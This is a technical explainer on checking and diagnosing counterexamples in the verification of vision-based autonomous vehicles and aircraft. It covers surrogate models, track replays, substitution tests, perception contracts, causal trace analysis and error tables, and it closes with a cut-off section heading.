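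The image model strongly affects the width of the tube. Earlier surrogates were often generative adversarial networks (GANs), which take random noise as an extra input to vary their images. The verifier has to allow for every value of the noise at every step. For the braking car, the gap between the bounds averaged 1.83 with a GAN and 0.48 with the noise-free model of Geng and colleagues. But a noise-free model produces only one image per state, so the analysis can't find a failure that depends on the light or the weather.

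*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* restores some variation through inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting. For aircraft taxiing, the researchers compare only image quality. Their verification results are for an emergency braking system, for which they divided starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. With a colour world model, they verified 4,677 cells, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all of which they had not yet analysed.

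Most of those failures would happen even with a perfect distance estimate, so they are not evidence against the perception network. In the paper's model, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. The failing cells make up 35% of the grid, and by the same calculation, no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the grid's starting states.

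The failing runs may also depend on unrealistic lighting. The lighting stayed fixed throughout each training run, but during verification it can change at every step, or 20 times a second. A crash that requires the light to flicker that fast is a violation in the surrogate system, but daylight is unlikely to cause it.

### Replaying a candidate on the original system

A violation found with a surrogate is only a candidate until someone reproduces it on the original system. To do this, an engineer sets the same starting state and conditions in the full simulator, runs the original network and controller, and computes the robustness value again. If the violation disappears, the engineer can compare the two runs step by step to find where the surrogate's image first led to a different action, then improve the surrogate around that state. If the violation came from bounds that were too wide,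 the engineer can split the cell or tighten the analysis. Verifiers commonly refine their approximations this way when a counterexample proves spurious.

A candidate can be replayed only if its values correspond to settings in the simulator, as distances, angles and brightness usually do. The noise input of a GAN has no such setting. Neither do the neuron values from the Audi study, so someone must first find a matching image. Cheng and colleagues suggest collecting more data or altering existing images to find one.

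Rechecking a counterexample within the surrogate gives weaker evidence that the failure is real. *Stochastic World Models* recomputes each unsafe run in higher-precision arithmetic, which guards against rounding errors but cannot reveal a mistake in the generated images. The paper acknowledges that no formal guarantee connects its surrogate to the camera.

Geng and colleagues ran the surrogate and the original loop from the same 20 states and compared the results. The average difference was at most 0.8% of the range of each state variable in three simple control tasks, and 4.45% for the braking car. Individual runs may differ by more, and a crash by a tiny margin in the surrogate could easily be a near miss in the original. The original images also came from simulators, so these figures don't include the difference between simulated images and those from a physical camera.

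The researchers' world model learns to generate images that lead the controller to take the same actions as the real ones. When they gave this goal an extreme weight, the images became much less accurate, but the runs stayed close to the originals. A surrogate trained this way is fitted to one controller and may not be accurate with another. Its images may also mislead someone looking for the cause of a crash.

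### From the simulator to a test track

A full simulator still differs from a road. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the difference by repeating simulated tests with a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and for how long. The specification was

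G ( dist > 2.5 m )

with the distance measured from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated it.

The researchers chose seven tests from these to run on the track. They used a Lincoln sedan, version 3.5 of the open-source driving software Apollo, and a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
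|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe tests all round | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, five of the eight runs of simulated failures (62.5%) were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 14 of the 15 runs of safe tests (93.3%) were safe. The eight runs repeat only two failures, so they are poor evidence about how often simulated failures in general are real. Even if the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate would extend from about 24% to 91%. The result is still good evidence that a simulated failure deserves a track test, since only 2% of the simulated tests failed.

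The evidence is even weaker for camera networks, because the car detected obstacles with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the researchers attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to a perception failure.

Only one test that was safe in simulation went wrong on the track. In simulation, the car and the pedestrian stayed at least 5.85 metres apart, further than in one of the tests classed as robustly safe, but on the track the distance shrank to 1.94 metres. The researchers had marked this test as risky because tests with similar settings failed. In this case, the results of neighbouring tests were a better warning than the robustness value.

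Identical settings also gave different results. In five track runs of another test, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Simulations varied as well. Fremont and colleagues simulated the settings recorded in four track runs five times each, and the five paths for each run were similar but not identical. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. Other simulators add their own variation, for instance through pedestrians that the tester doesn't control.

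The simulated paths were much closer to each other than to the track run. Their average difference along the path was 0.17 to 0.37 from one another and 0.90 to 1.39 from the track run, on a scale that treats one metre and one second as equal. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model the slight uphill slope correctly. Differences in rendering and sensor data may also matter, but the researchers could not separate their effects.

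### When the surroundings change

A model of perception that was accurate when engineers built it can be wrong in a new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure how likely such a model is to still hold there. Their model is a table of probabilities like the one used for TaxiNet, except that each entry is an interval, such as 10% to 25%, because the data are limited. The table divides the true positions into small regions, or tiles. A model checker then calculates the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.

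To test the table elsewhere, the researchers record new runs and estimate the new probabilities from them. For each tile, they draw many plausible sets of probabilities from this estimate and calculate the fraction that fall inside the old intervals. This fraction is the confidence that the old model still applies to that tile, and the median over all tiles is the system's score.

They tried this on a simulated agent that moves to a waypoint using noisy position estimates. Four fresh sets of runs from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates all scored 0. The agent's success rate in those ten ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%. The scores separate the two groups perfectly, but the researchers had left out smaller shifts that they could not classify with confidence. The agent also had no camera, and for its vision-based example,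 a car that has to climb a hill, the paper reports scores only for the original conditions.

The waypoint experiment also shows how pessimistic such a model can be. In the original environment, the model allowed for a success rate as low as 58%, although the agent succeeded in every recorded run. Changing the tile width from 1 unit to half a unit raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998 for the same agent. An engineer who relied on the 0.036 figure would be trying to explain failures that the coarse tiles had introduced.

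A score near zero means the old model's guarantees and counterexamples both need to be recomputed. A good score doesn't confirm any particular counterexample, because a median can be high even when almost half of the tiles fit badly, and the failure may lie in one of those tiles.

### Checks before anyone explains the failure

The following checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

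1. Make sure that there is a concrete input. An undecided cell is not a counterexample, and a set of neuron values becomes one only when somebody finds an image that produces it.
2. Feed that input to the original network, with the same image processing and number format as in the vehicle, and confirm the wrong output.
3. Ask whether the conditions can occur. Images without texture and light that flickers 20 times a second are reasons to correct the model of the environment.
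4. Ask whether any controller could have prevented the failure from that starting state, and whether the violation matters. On the test track, a pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre of the car violated the specification even when standing well clear of its side.
5. Replay the run in the full simulator with the original network and controller.
6. Repeat it with identical settings and record how often it fails. A failure that occurs half the time has about a 3% chance of staying hidden in five repeats (0.5⁵). An intermittent failure is still a failure, but whoever later changes one feature to test a cause will need many runs on each side of the comparison.
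7. Vary the settings slightly. If the violation is smaller than the usual difference between repeats, or vanishes at every neighbouring setting, an explanation based on that one run is unlikely to hold.
8. Run a few of the surviving cases on a track. At GoMentum, eight people needed half a day to set up the pedestrian scenario and another half day for about 25 runs, so only a handful of counterexamples will ever get this far.

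## Did the perception network cause the system to fail?

A failure that passes these checks is real, but the perception network may have contributed little to it. Networks often make errors that cause no accident, and a car can crash even when its network has labelled every image correctly.

In an invented example, a car with an emergency-braking system drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. Ten times a second, a network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to any vehicle ahead. When the estimate is 40 metres or less, the controller brakes fully until the car stops. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, so the car normally stops 15 metres short of the vehicle.

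| What happens | Distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses the vehicle for one second, from 80 m to 60 m | 40 m | Stops 15 m short |
| The network misses the vehicle for one second, from 40 m to 20 m | 20 m | Crashes at 32 km/h |
| The network misses nothing, but the vehicle first comes into view at 20 m, round a bend | 20 m | Crashes at 32 km/h |

If the network fails to detect an obstacle for one second, the error has no effect when the obstacle is 80 metres away but causes a crash when it is 40 metres away. When the obstacle is round a bend, the crash is just as bad even though the network made no error, and no controller could have stopped the car in time with the brakes it had.

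The number of consecutive misses matters too. The car travels 2 metres between images, so seven misses in a row, starting at 40 metres, delay braking until 26 metres, which is just enough to avoid a crash. An eighth delays it until 24 metres, and the car crashes. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) argues that analysing the whole system can be more precise than analysing the network alone, because a whole-system analysis can disregard occasional misclassifications.

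### Perfect and always-wrong perception

An engineer can work out where a network error could matter before looking at any images. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, do this by replacing the network with two imaginary ones, of which one is always right and the other always wrong. Neither needs an image, so the search covers only a few numbers, such as the starting speed and distance. Let *U*⁺ be the set of starts that are safe with perfect perception and *U*⁻ the set that are safe with always-wrong perception. The region of uncertainty is

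*U*⁺ \ *U*⁻

or in words, the starts that are safe if the network is right and unsafe if it is wrong. Starts outside *U*⁺ fail however good the network is. A second tool then looks for images that the real network misclassifies within the region, and the falsifier runs the complete system with them. If the errors turn out to be harmless, the region is updated and the search continues.

The first case study is a simulated braking system with radar and a camera. The radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on AlexNet, an image classifier, to detect cars ahead. The starting speed ranged from 0 to 40 miles per hour and the starting distance from 0 to 60 metres. The region of uncertainty lies beyond 30 metres because the classifier matters only there.

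To find AlexNet's errors, the researchers made pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran AlexNet on 1,000 of these pictures and interpolated between the results to map where it fails. The map's prediction differed from AlexNet's output on 8.7% of 300 further pictures. The map showed that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and recognise those in either lane.

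Running the system with misclassified pictures gave these results, among others:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 |

The classifier was wrong in all six cases, but only three ended in a collision. For two of the collisions, Dreossi and colleagues moved the car in the picture from the middle of the road to one side, where AlexNet should recognise it, and kept the speed and distance the same. The robustness values rose to 9.09 and 12.41, which is good evidence that those two collisions depended on the misclassification.

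They also tested Inception-v3, a more accurate classifier, and found an isolated error on a picture of a car 4.88 metres away. At that distance the system uses the radar, so the error had no effect.

In a second study, a simulated car used a network to brake for cows. The network was 95% accurate on its validation images. Most of the misclassified images the researchers tried led to a collision, but they give no count. Here they searched for the network's errors directly, without first working out a region of uncertainty.

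The method has a weakness that the braking examples don't reveal. A network that is wrong only some of the time can be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. If a detection flickers on and off, a car may begin a lane change, abandon it halfway and crash, whereas a consistently wrong network would have kept it safely in its lane. The region of uncertainty leaves out starting states from which this can happen.

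### Replacing the network's output with the truth

An engineer who already has a counterexample can make half of this comparison by repeating the run with the simulator's true values in place of the network's output. If the run now meets the specification, the network's errors were necessary for the failure. Every failing TaxiNet run passed this substitution test.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. One network detects the car ahead and another detects the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three controllers, three road shapes and six kinds of weather. All 54 were safe when the controllers used true values instead of the networks' outputs. With the networks, the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, but the 45 in rain and fog all ended in a collision or a departure from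 the lane.

The test can also be narrowed to a single output or a short stretch of the run. In the invented braking example, supplying the true distance between 80 and 60 metres changes nothing, while supplying it between 40 and 20 metres prevents the crash.

A successful substitution shows that better perception would have been enough to prevent the failure, but the controller may also be at fault. In the AlexNet collision at 25 miles per hour, for example, the car started 40 metres from the obstacle, and the radar could measure the distance once the car was within 30 metres. Stopping from that speed within 30 metres takes a deceleration of only about 2.1 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. Dreossi and colleagues don't say why the system still hit the obstacle. An engineer should find out before retraining the classifier, because a controller that made better use of the radar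 might not need the camera's warning at that speed.

Miao and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of controller matters. They trained a model to estimate, from the networks' output, the range of states the car might be in. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states. This correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. Of the 12 that remained unsafe, nine used the first controller, three the second and none the third, although all three controllers had been safe in every scenario when given true values. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to moments when the true state lay outside the estimated range. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why none of the failures involved the third controller. This controller may keep the car in states that the model estimates well.

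If substituting true distances for the network's estimates doesn't prevent a crash, the network may still be at fault. Suppose somebody sets the braking threshold to 20 metres by mistake, and the network also misses the vehicle. Given true distances, the car brakes at 20 metres and still crashes, and if only the threshold is corrected, it never brakes. Preventing the crash requires replacing both, so an engineer who tests one component at a time would conclude that neither was at fault.

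### The same comparison for every starting state

Chakraborty and Bansal's analysis of TaxiNet in effect runs the substitution test from every point on a grid of starting states. Let *l*(*x*) be the plane's distance from the edge of the runway in state *x*, with negative values once it has left the runway. In discrete steps, the smallest distance that the plane will reach from *x* is

*V*(*x*) = min( *l*(*x*), *V*(next(*x*)) )

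where next(*x*) is the state one step later. The computer works backwards from the end of the run, and a start is unsafe if *V*(*x*) ≤ 0. The starts that are unsafe with the network's estimates but safe with true values are the ones for which the network's errors are necessary for the failure.

Many of these lay near the edges of the runway. When the plane was close to an edge and pointed away from the centre, little of the runway was in view, and the network's estimates were unusually poor. The unsafe set was also larger to the right of the centreline than to the left, but it was symmetrical when true values replaced the network's estimates. Chakraborty and Bansal trace the difference to the camera on the right wing, which has a narrower view of the runway when the plane is on the right. These would count as perception failures in a substitution test, but moving or adding a camera might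 be a better repair than retraining the network.

They also studied a wheeled robot that navigates an office. Its state has five dimensions, and the grid had about 24 million points. The analysis took 6.5 days, whereas simulating a run from every point would have taken an estimated 11,000 days. Among other failures, the robot tried to drive through gaps too narrow for its body, and it drove into one particular wall until the researchers changed the wall's colour.

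Substitution is harder for this robot because its network outputs a waypoint to drive towards, and the simulator has a true position for every object but no true waypoint. The researchers reasoned that the robot is manoeuvrable enough to avoid a collision from any start outside an obstacle, so they attributed every failure from such a start to the vision-based controller. That controller also includes a conventional planner, which turns the waypoint into a smooth path, so the comparison can't separate the planner's errors from the network's.

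Each extra dimension multiplies the number of grid points. Chakraborty and colleagues used a learned approximation of the unsafe set instead of a grid in their 2024 study of TaxiNet. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach when the camera image may undergo certain geometric changes. If the set includes unsafe states, the system may not actually be able to reach them, so somebody still has to find a real run that does.

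### How much error the controller can tolerate

A perception contract states which estimates are acceptable in each true state. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues judge an estimate by what the system does with it, not by the size of the error. For instance, a lane-keeping car can tolerate a larger error in the middle of the lane than at its edge.

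The definition starts from an invariant *I*, a set of safe states that the system never leaves if its perception is perfect. The contract *C* assigns a set of permitted estimates *C*(*x*) to each state *x* and has to meet two conditions:

1. Correctness: if *x* is in *I* and the controller acts on any estimate in *C*(*x*), the next state is also in *I*.
2. Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the network's estimate is in *C*(*x*).

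If both hold and the system starts in *I*, it stays safe. For the braking car at 20 metres per second, the invariant is that the car is at least 25 metres from the vehicle when it starts to brake. The contract is then:

| True distance | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|
| 27 m or more | Any distance, or no detection |
| From 25 m to just under 27 m | 40 m or less |

At 30 metres the contract allows the network to miss the vehicle completely, because the car will still be 28 metres away when the next image arrives. At 26 metres it allows an estimate that is up to 14 metres too long. Estimates that are too short never break this contract, since they only make the car brake early. With a controller that changes lanes instead of braking, a short estimate could be dangerous, because the car might pull out too early. A contract therefore has to be worked out again whenever the controller changes.

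An engineer can check a failed run against the contract step by step. In the run with eight misses, the contract permits the first seven but not the eighth, at 26 metres. The eighth image was therefore the last chance to prevent the crash, although a detection in any of the seven earlier images would also have prevented it. If the contract permits every estimate in a failed run, the proof of correctness must have relied on a wrong assumption, for example about the brakes, and the engineer should look for that assumption instead of examining the network.

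The check can also expose a dangerous error in a run that ended safely. Astorga and colleagues give the example of a car driving on a dry road. The contract also covers other speeds and wet roads, so an estimate that did no harm in that run can still violate it.

Engineers can prove correctness but can only test conformance, because nobody can describe every image a camera might record. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, learn the contract from samples. They fit a curve to the network's typical estimate in each state and add a margin wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates. They then compute every state the system could reach if its estimates stayed within the margin. If some of these states break the requirement, the algorithm divides the starting states into smaller groups, drops the environments in which perception is worst, and learns a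 new contract.

They tried this on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, varying the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a set of lighting conditions in which the aircraft lands safely if its estimates stay within the contract. Most of the conditions it removed were very dark or very bright. It also removed some conditions with nearly normal light and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees) to the runway, where glare hid the points on the runway that the network has to detect, although the same sun angles helped in dimmer light.

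Simulations mostly supported the division. All 30 random runs under the remaining conditions ended in safe landings. Under the removed conditions, eight of ten runs violated the requirement. The other two were safe, which is possible because the algorithm removed conditions whenever it couldn't establish that they were safe.

The contract covered 92.4% of the sampled estimates. The safety argument doesn't apply to a run that contains an estimate outside the contract, and one of the 30 safe runs left the set of states the researchers had calculated. For a drone that flies through gates, Li and colleagues had to accept a contract that covered only 72.4% of the samples.

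*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends perception contracts from staying within a safe set to stability, where the system settles towards its intended state despite perception errors. But Peper and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how changes in visual conditions affect these contracts.

### Finding the part of the trace that matters

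A trace may contain dozens of signals over thousands of time steps, but the violation often depends on very few of them. In *Trace Diagnostics Using Temporal Implicants* (2015), Ferrère, Maler and Ničković look for a temporal implicant, a set of signal values at certain times that makes the specification false regardless of the rest of the trace.

The search follows the structure of the formula. If "A and B" is false, one false part is enough to show it, but if "A or B" is false, both parts are needed. If "always A" is false, one moment when A is false is enough. If "A at some moment in the first 10 seconds" is false, the evidence has to cover all 10 seconds. A selection rule picks one option when there are several, such as multiple moments that each break an "always".

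For TaxiNet's weaker requirement, F[0,10] G ( |CTE| ≤ 1.5 ), the result can be a single value. If the plane is 2.1 metres off the centreline at 28 seconds, that value is a complete implicant, because the plane is too far out at 28 seconds whichever moment in the first 10 seconds is chosen as its arrival at the centreline. An engineer can ignore the rest of the 30-second trace when checking that the requirement is false, but not when asking why the plane drifted.

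### Actual causes in a trace

An implicant is sufficient for the violation, but changing a cause should also change the outcome. When two faults are each enough to produce the failure, changing one thing at a time finds no cause, as the wrongly set braking threshold showed.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause deals with such cases. Roughly, an event is an actual cause if some set of other changes would leave the outcome as it was, and changing the event as well would then alter the outcome. In *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, from 2009, Beer and colleagues adapt this to traces. An entry is the value of one signal at one step. They call an entry bottom-valued if its value can only count against the specification, such as a 0 where the formula needs the signal to be true. They cut the trace off at the first step where the specification is definitely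 false. An entry is then a cause of the failure if there is a set *A* of other bottom-valued entries such that

1. flipping every entry in *A* leaves the specification false, and
2. flipping the entry itself as well makes it no longer false.

The set *A* may be empty. Suppose that a car must brake and switch on its hazard lights whenever an obstacle is near:

G ( near → (brake and lights) )

An invented trace, with 1 for true and 0 for false, is:

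| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| detected | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| brake | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The specification first fails at step 2, so step 3 is left out. Flipping "near" at step 2 to 0 repairs the trace on its own, so that entry is a cause with *A* empty. Flipping "brake" alone doesn't help, because the lights are still off. But if *A* contains "lights" at step 2, flipping the lights leaves the specification false and flipping "brake" as well repairs it, so "brake" at step 2 is a cause. "Lights" at step 2 is also a cause, by the same argument with the roles exchanged. Nothing at steps 0 and 1 is a cause, because the requirement holds there and flipping bottom-valued entries can't break it.

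Beer and colleagues built the method into RuleBase PE, IBM's verification tool, which marks the causes with red dots on the trace. Finding the exact set of causes can take too long, so the tool uses a faster approximation.

The method marks only signals that appear in the formula, and a system-level specification doesn't mention the perception network. In the example, "detected" can never receive a dot, even if the missed detection is the reason the car didn't brake. The method also flips values in the trace without rerunning the controller, so it explains why the formula is false for this trace, but not why the system produced the trace.

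An engineer can narrow down which component is at fault by adding a requirement for each one. Here, "whenever an obstacle is near, the network detects it" fails at step 2, while "whenever the network detects an obstacle, the car brakes" holds at every step, which points to the network. A perception contract serves the same purpose when the network outputs a distance instead of a yes or no.

The definition also settles the case of the wrong threshold if the two components replace the trace entries. Suppose *A* contains the threshold. Correcting the threshold alone doesn't prevent the crash, but correcting the network as well does, so the network's miss is an actual cause. Swapping their roles shows that the wrong threshold is also an actual cause, and the engineer has to repair both.

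## What do the failing scenes have in common?

Tracing the fault through a single run explains only that run. A search may return hundreds of failures, and an engineer deciding what to test or repair next needs to know whether they come from hundreds of separate problems or just a few.

### The error table

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, introduced the error table while testing squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in road images. Their image generator pasted one to three cars onto a picture of a road. Its 14 settings were the background (one of 35), the model of each car (one of 36), each car's sideways position *x* and distance *z*, and the whole picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour.

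An image counted as a counterexample if its precision (the share of reported cars that were real) or its recall (the share of real cars that the network reported) fell below 0.75. If the network finds every car but also reports one that isn't there, an image with two cars fails with a precision of 2/3, while an image with three cars passes with exactly 3/4. In the table, failures of this type would therefore seem to depend on the number of cars even if the network made the mistake equally often in two-car and three-car images.

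The paper illustrates the table with three rows:

| Background ID | Brightness | x | z | Environment | Car model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Tunnel | Toyota |
| 27 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Forest | BMW |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Forest | Toyota |

Background ID, brightness, *x* and *z* are explicit features, meaning the sampler chose their values. Car model and environment are implicit features, which are descriptions that the user adds. The sampler can select background 11 or 27 but not "forest", though an engineer learns much more from "forest" than from an ID number.

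Dreossi and colleagues also analyse ordered features, such as brightness, separately from unordered ones, such as the background. An average brightness is meaningful, but averaging backgrounds 11 and 27 gives background 19, which is just a different picture.

### Values that recur together

For unordered features, Dreossi and colleagues count combinations of values. The simplest analysis, which finds the most common value in each column, can mislead. White may be the most common car colour among the failures and forest the most common environment, even if no failure shows a white car in a forest.

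The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. A row with 20 unordered features contains 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 combinations. Dreossi and colleagues suggest limiting their size. A limit of three features leaves 1,350 combinations per row, but the search then can't find patterns that need more than three.

With 35 backgrounds and 36 possible models for each of three cars, there are about 1.6 million combinations (35 × 36³), so a few hundred counterexamples will seldom contain the same one twice. Implicit features such as "forest" and "white car" help because many more of the counterexamples will share them.

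Dreossi and colleagues applied the analysis to 500 counterexamples. Thirteen of them showed the same combination of a forest road, one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. The researchers summarise this as the model failing to detect white cars that are driving away on forest roads. The count doesn't support such a strong claim. Those 13 images make up 2.6% of the failures, and the count doesn't show whether the white car was the one the network missed or how many images with the same combination the network got right.

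### Base rates

Suppose that 1,000 simulated scenes include 100 failures, and that 90 of the failures are in forests. Whether forests are a problem depends on how many of the 1,000 scenes were in forests:

| Forest scenes | Other scenes | Failure rate in forests | Failure rate elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 90/900 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% | 1 |
| 500 | 500 | 90/500 = 18% | 10/500 = 2% | 9 |

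The error table is the same in both cases. If 90% of all scenes are in forests, then 90% of failures will be there even when forests make no difference. The correction is to divide one failure rate by the other:

ratio = (failures with the feature ÷ scenes with it) / (failures without it ÷ scenes without it)

A ratio of 1 means that the feature tells an engineer nothing about the risk of failure. If *q* is the share of failures that have the feature and *p* is its share of all scenes, the same ratio is

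[ *q* / (1 − *q*) ] / [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ]

The white-car pattern looks much weaker after a calculation of this kind. In a separate test of squeezeDet, Dreossi and colleagues found 103 failures in 10,000 uniformly sampled images, or about 1%. At that rate, 500 failures would take about 48,500 images. If 1% of those images showed the white-car combination (an invented figure, since the paper gives none), there would be 485 of them. Thirteen failures among those would be 2.7%, about 2.6 times the usual rate, but the network would still have handled more than 97% of them correctly.

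Base rates can also be uneven unintentionally. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) prints the Scenic program for TaxiNet. The program picks any of six cloud types with equal probability in the two thirds of runs that are dry, but only types 3, 4 and 5 in the rainy third. Types 3, 4 and 5 therefore each appear in 2/9 of the runs, and the other types in 1/9 each. Even if clouds had no effect, an error table would contain twice as many failures under type 4 as under type 1.

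When a sampler picks every car model equally often, raw counts rank the models fairly, apart from chance. In a second analysis, Dreossi and colleagues found that a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat appeared most often in uniformly sampled counterexamples. They point out that all three have unusual designs. But raw counts can't show in the same way whether being white matters, because the library may contain more white cars than yellow ones.

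Keeping the passing runs is the surest way to get base rates. With only the failures saved, an engineer can still estimate *p* quickly by drawing new scenes from the same program without simulating them. But this doesn't show how often the system fails, and it doesn't recover the robustness values of the passing runs, some of which were near misses. Saved passing runs can also reveal that the table is missing a column. If a passing run and a failing run have the same entries in every column, the difference in outcome came from something the table doesn't include.

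Standard data-analysis software can calculate the failure rate for each feature value. For instance, Data Science Utils' *Generate Error Analysis Report* documents a function that groups all predictions by feature value and lists the groups with the highest error rates first. The function's default minimum group size is one, so a value that occurs in only one scene is listed at the top if that scene failed. Even two failures in three scenes are weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 9% to 99%.

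Searching many combinations makes chance findings more likely. If an engineer tests 1,350 combinations that have no effect, about 68 will pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. To correct for this, the engineer can pick the interesting combinations from one set of runs and measure their failure rates on another.

Dreossi and colleagues did something similar. They restricted the sampler to the parts of the space that their analysis had picked out and generated 10,000 more images, which produced 329 failures. The same number of images sampled uniformly from the whole space produced 103, so failures were about three times as common in the restricted region. These counts don't show which of the restrictions mattered. A Halton sequence over the whole space, chosen without using the error table, produced 287 failures. That is surprising, because a sequence that covers the space evenly should produce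 failures at about the same rate as uniform sampling. The paper doesn't explain this result, and until somebody does, it is hard to credit the threefold gain entirely to the error table.

### The first principal component

For ordered features, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis. They treat each counterexample as a point with one coordinate per feature. The first principal component is the direction in which these points spread out most, written as a vector of length 1 with one entry per feature.

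Suppose a network misses cars at every position on the road but only at one brightness. The failures then form a long, thin cloud along the position axis, and the first component is close to (1, 0) for position and brightness. Dreossi and colleagues interpret a small entry as marking a feature on which the failure depends, and a large entry as marking a "don't care", a feature that can change without ending the failure. This interpretation is correct for this example.

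The paper doesn't apply its rule consistently. In the 500 counterexamples, the largest entries were 0.74 for the first car's *x* position, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast. The paper concludes that the model is not robust to changes in these three features, although under its rule the features with the largest entries matter least. The second analysis produced a similar vector, with 0.77 for *x*, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness. This time the paper follows the rule and reaches the opposite conclusion about position, that the model is less sensitive to where the cars are than to alterations of the image.

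The rule also fails when the features have different ranges. Let *x* be uniform between 0 and 1 and brightness uniform between 0.9 and 1.1, and suppose that failures are completely independent of both. The variance of a uniform feature is its range squared, divided by 12:

position: 1² / 12 = 0.083

brightness: 0.2² / 12 = 0.0033

The variance of the failures is 25 times as large in position as in brightness, so the first component is (1, 0), apart from random variation. The brightness entry is small only because of the narrow brightness range chosen for the sampler, but under the rule it would mean that the failures depend on brightness.

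The result also depends on whether the software first subtracts each column's average. The paper describes a singular value decomposition of the matrix of samples and does not mention this step. Without it, the decomposition finds the direction in which the points lie furthest from zero rather than from their own centre. Brightness values are all close to 1, so the vector for the same failures becomes about (0.47, 0.88). Brightness now has the larger entry, which reverses the rule's answer.

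An engineer can remove both problems by subtracting the averages and dividing each feature by its range, or by its standard deviation among all sampled scenes. Dividing by the standard deviation among the failures instead would give every column a variance of 1 and erase the evidence that failures occupy a narrow part of the range.

Rescaling doesn't make the rule reliable, however. Here are four invented cases in which both features run from 0 to 1 after rescaling:

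| Where the failures are | Variance of position | Variance of brightness | First component | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 0.083 | 0.083 | Any direction, decided by chance | Nothing reliable |
| Darkest quarter | 0.083 | 0.005 | (1, 0) | Brightness matters (correct) |
| Darkest tenth and brightest tenth | 0.083 | 0.203 | (0, 1) | Only position matters (wrong) |
| Wherever position and brightness differ by less than 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.076 | (0.71, 0.71) | Neither matters (wrong) |

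In the third case, the failures depend only on brightness, but they lie at both ends of its range, so they are more spread out than the scenes as a whole. In the fourth, they depend on how the two features relate, so they have a small spread in the direction (0.71, −0.71). This direction is the last principal component, and the rule uses only the first.

With more than two features, a feature may also have a small entry because another one spreads slightly more. The squares of the entries add up to 1, and in the analysis of 500 counterexamples the three largest make up 94% of that. The other seven ordered features share the remaining 6%, so under the rule the failures depend on all seven. They may, but the vector would look much the same if some of those features had no effect.

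A simpler check, which avoids most of these problems, is to divide each feature's variance among the failures by its variance among all sampled scenes. The ratio is 1 if the feature has no effect, 0.06 if the failures are in the darkest quarter and 2.4 if they are at the two extremes, so a value far from 1 in either direction is worth investigating. The check still misses the diagonal case, where the ratio is 0.92 for both features. Finding that case requires plotting failure rates for pairs of features.

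### When the sampler chases failures

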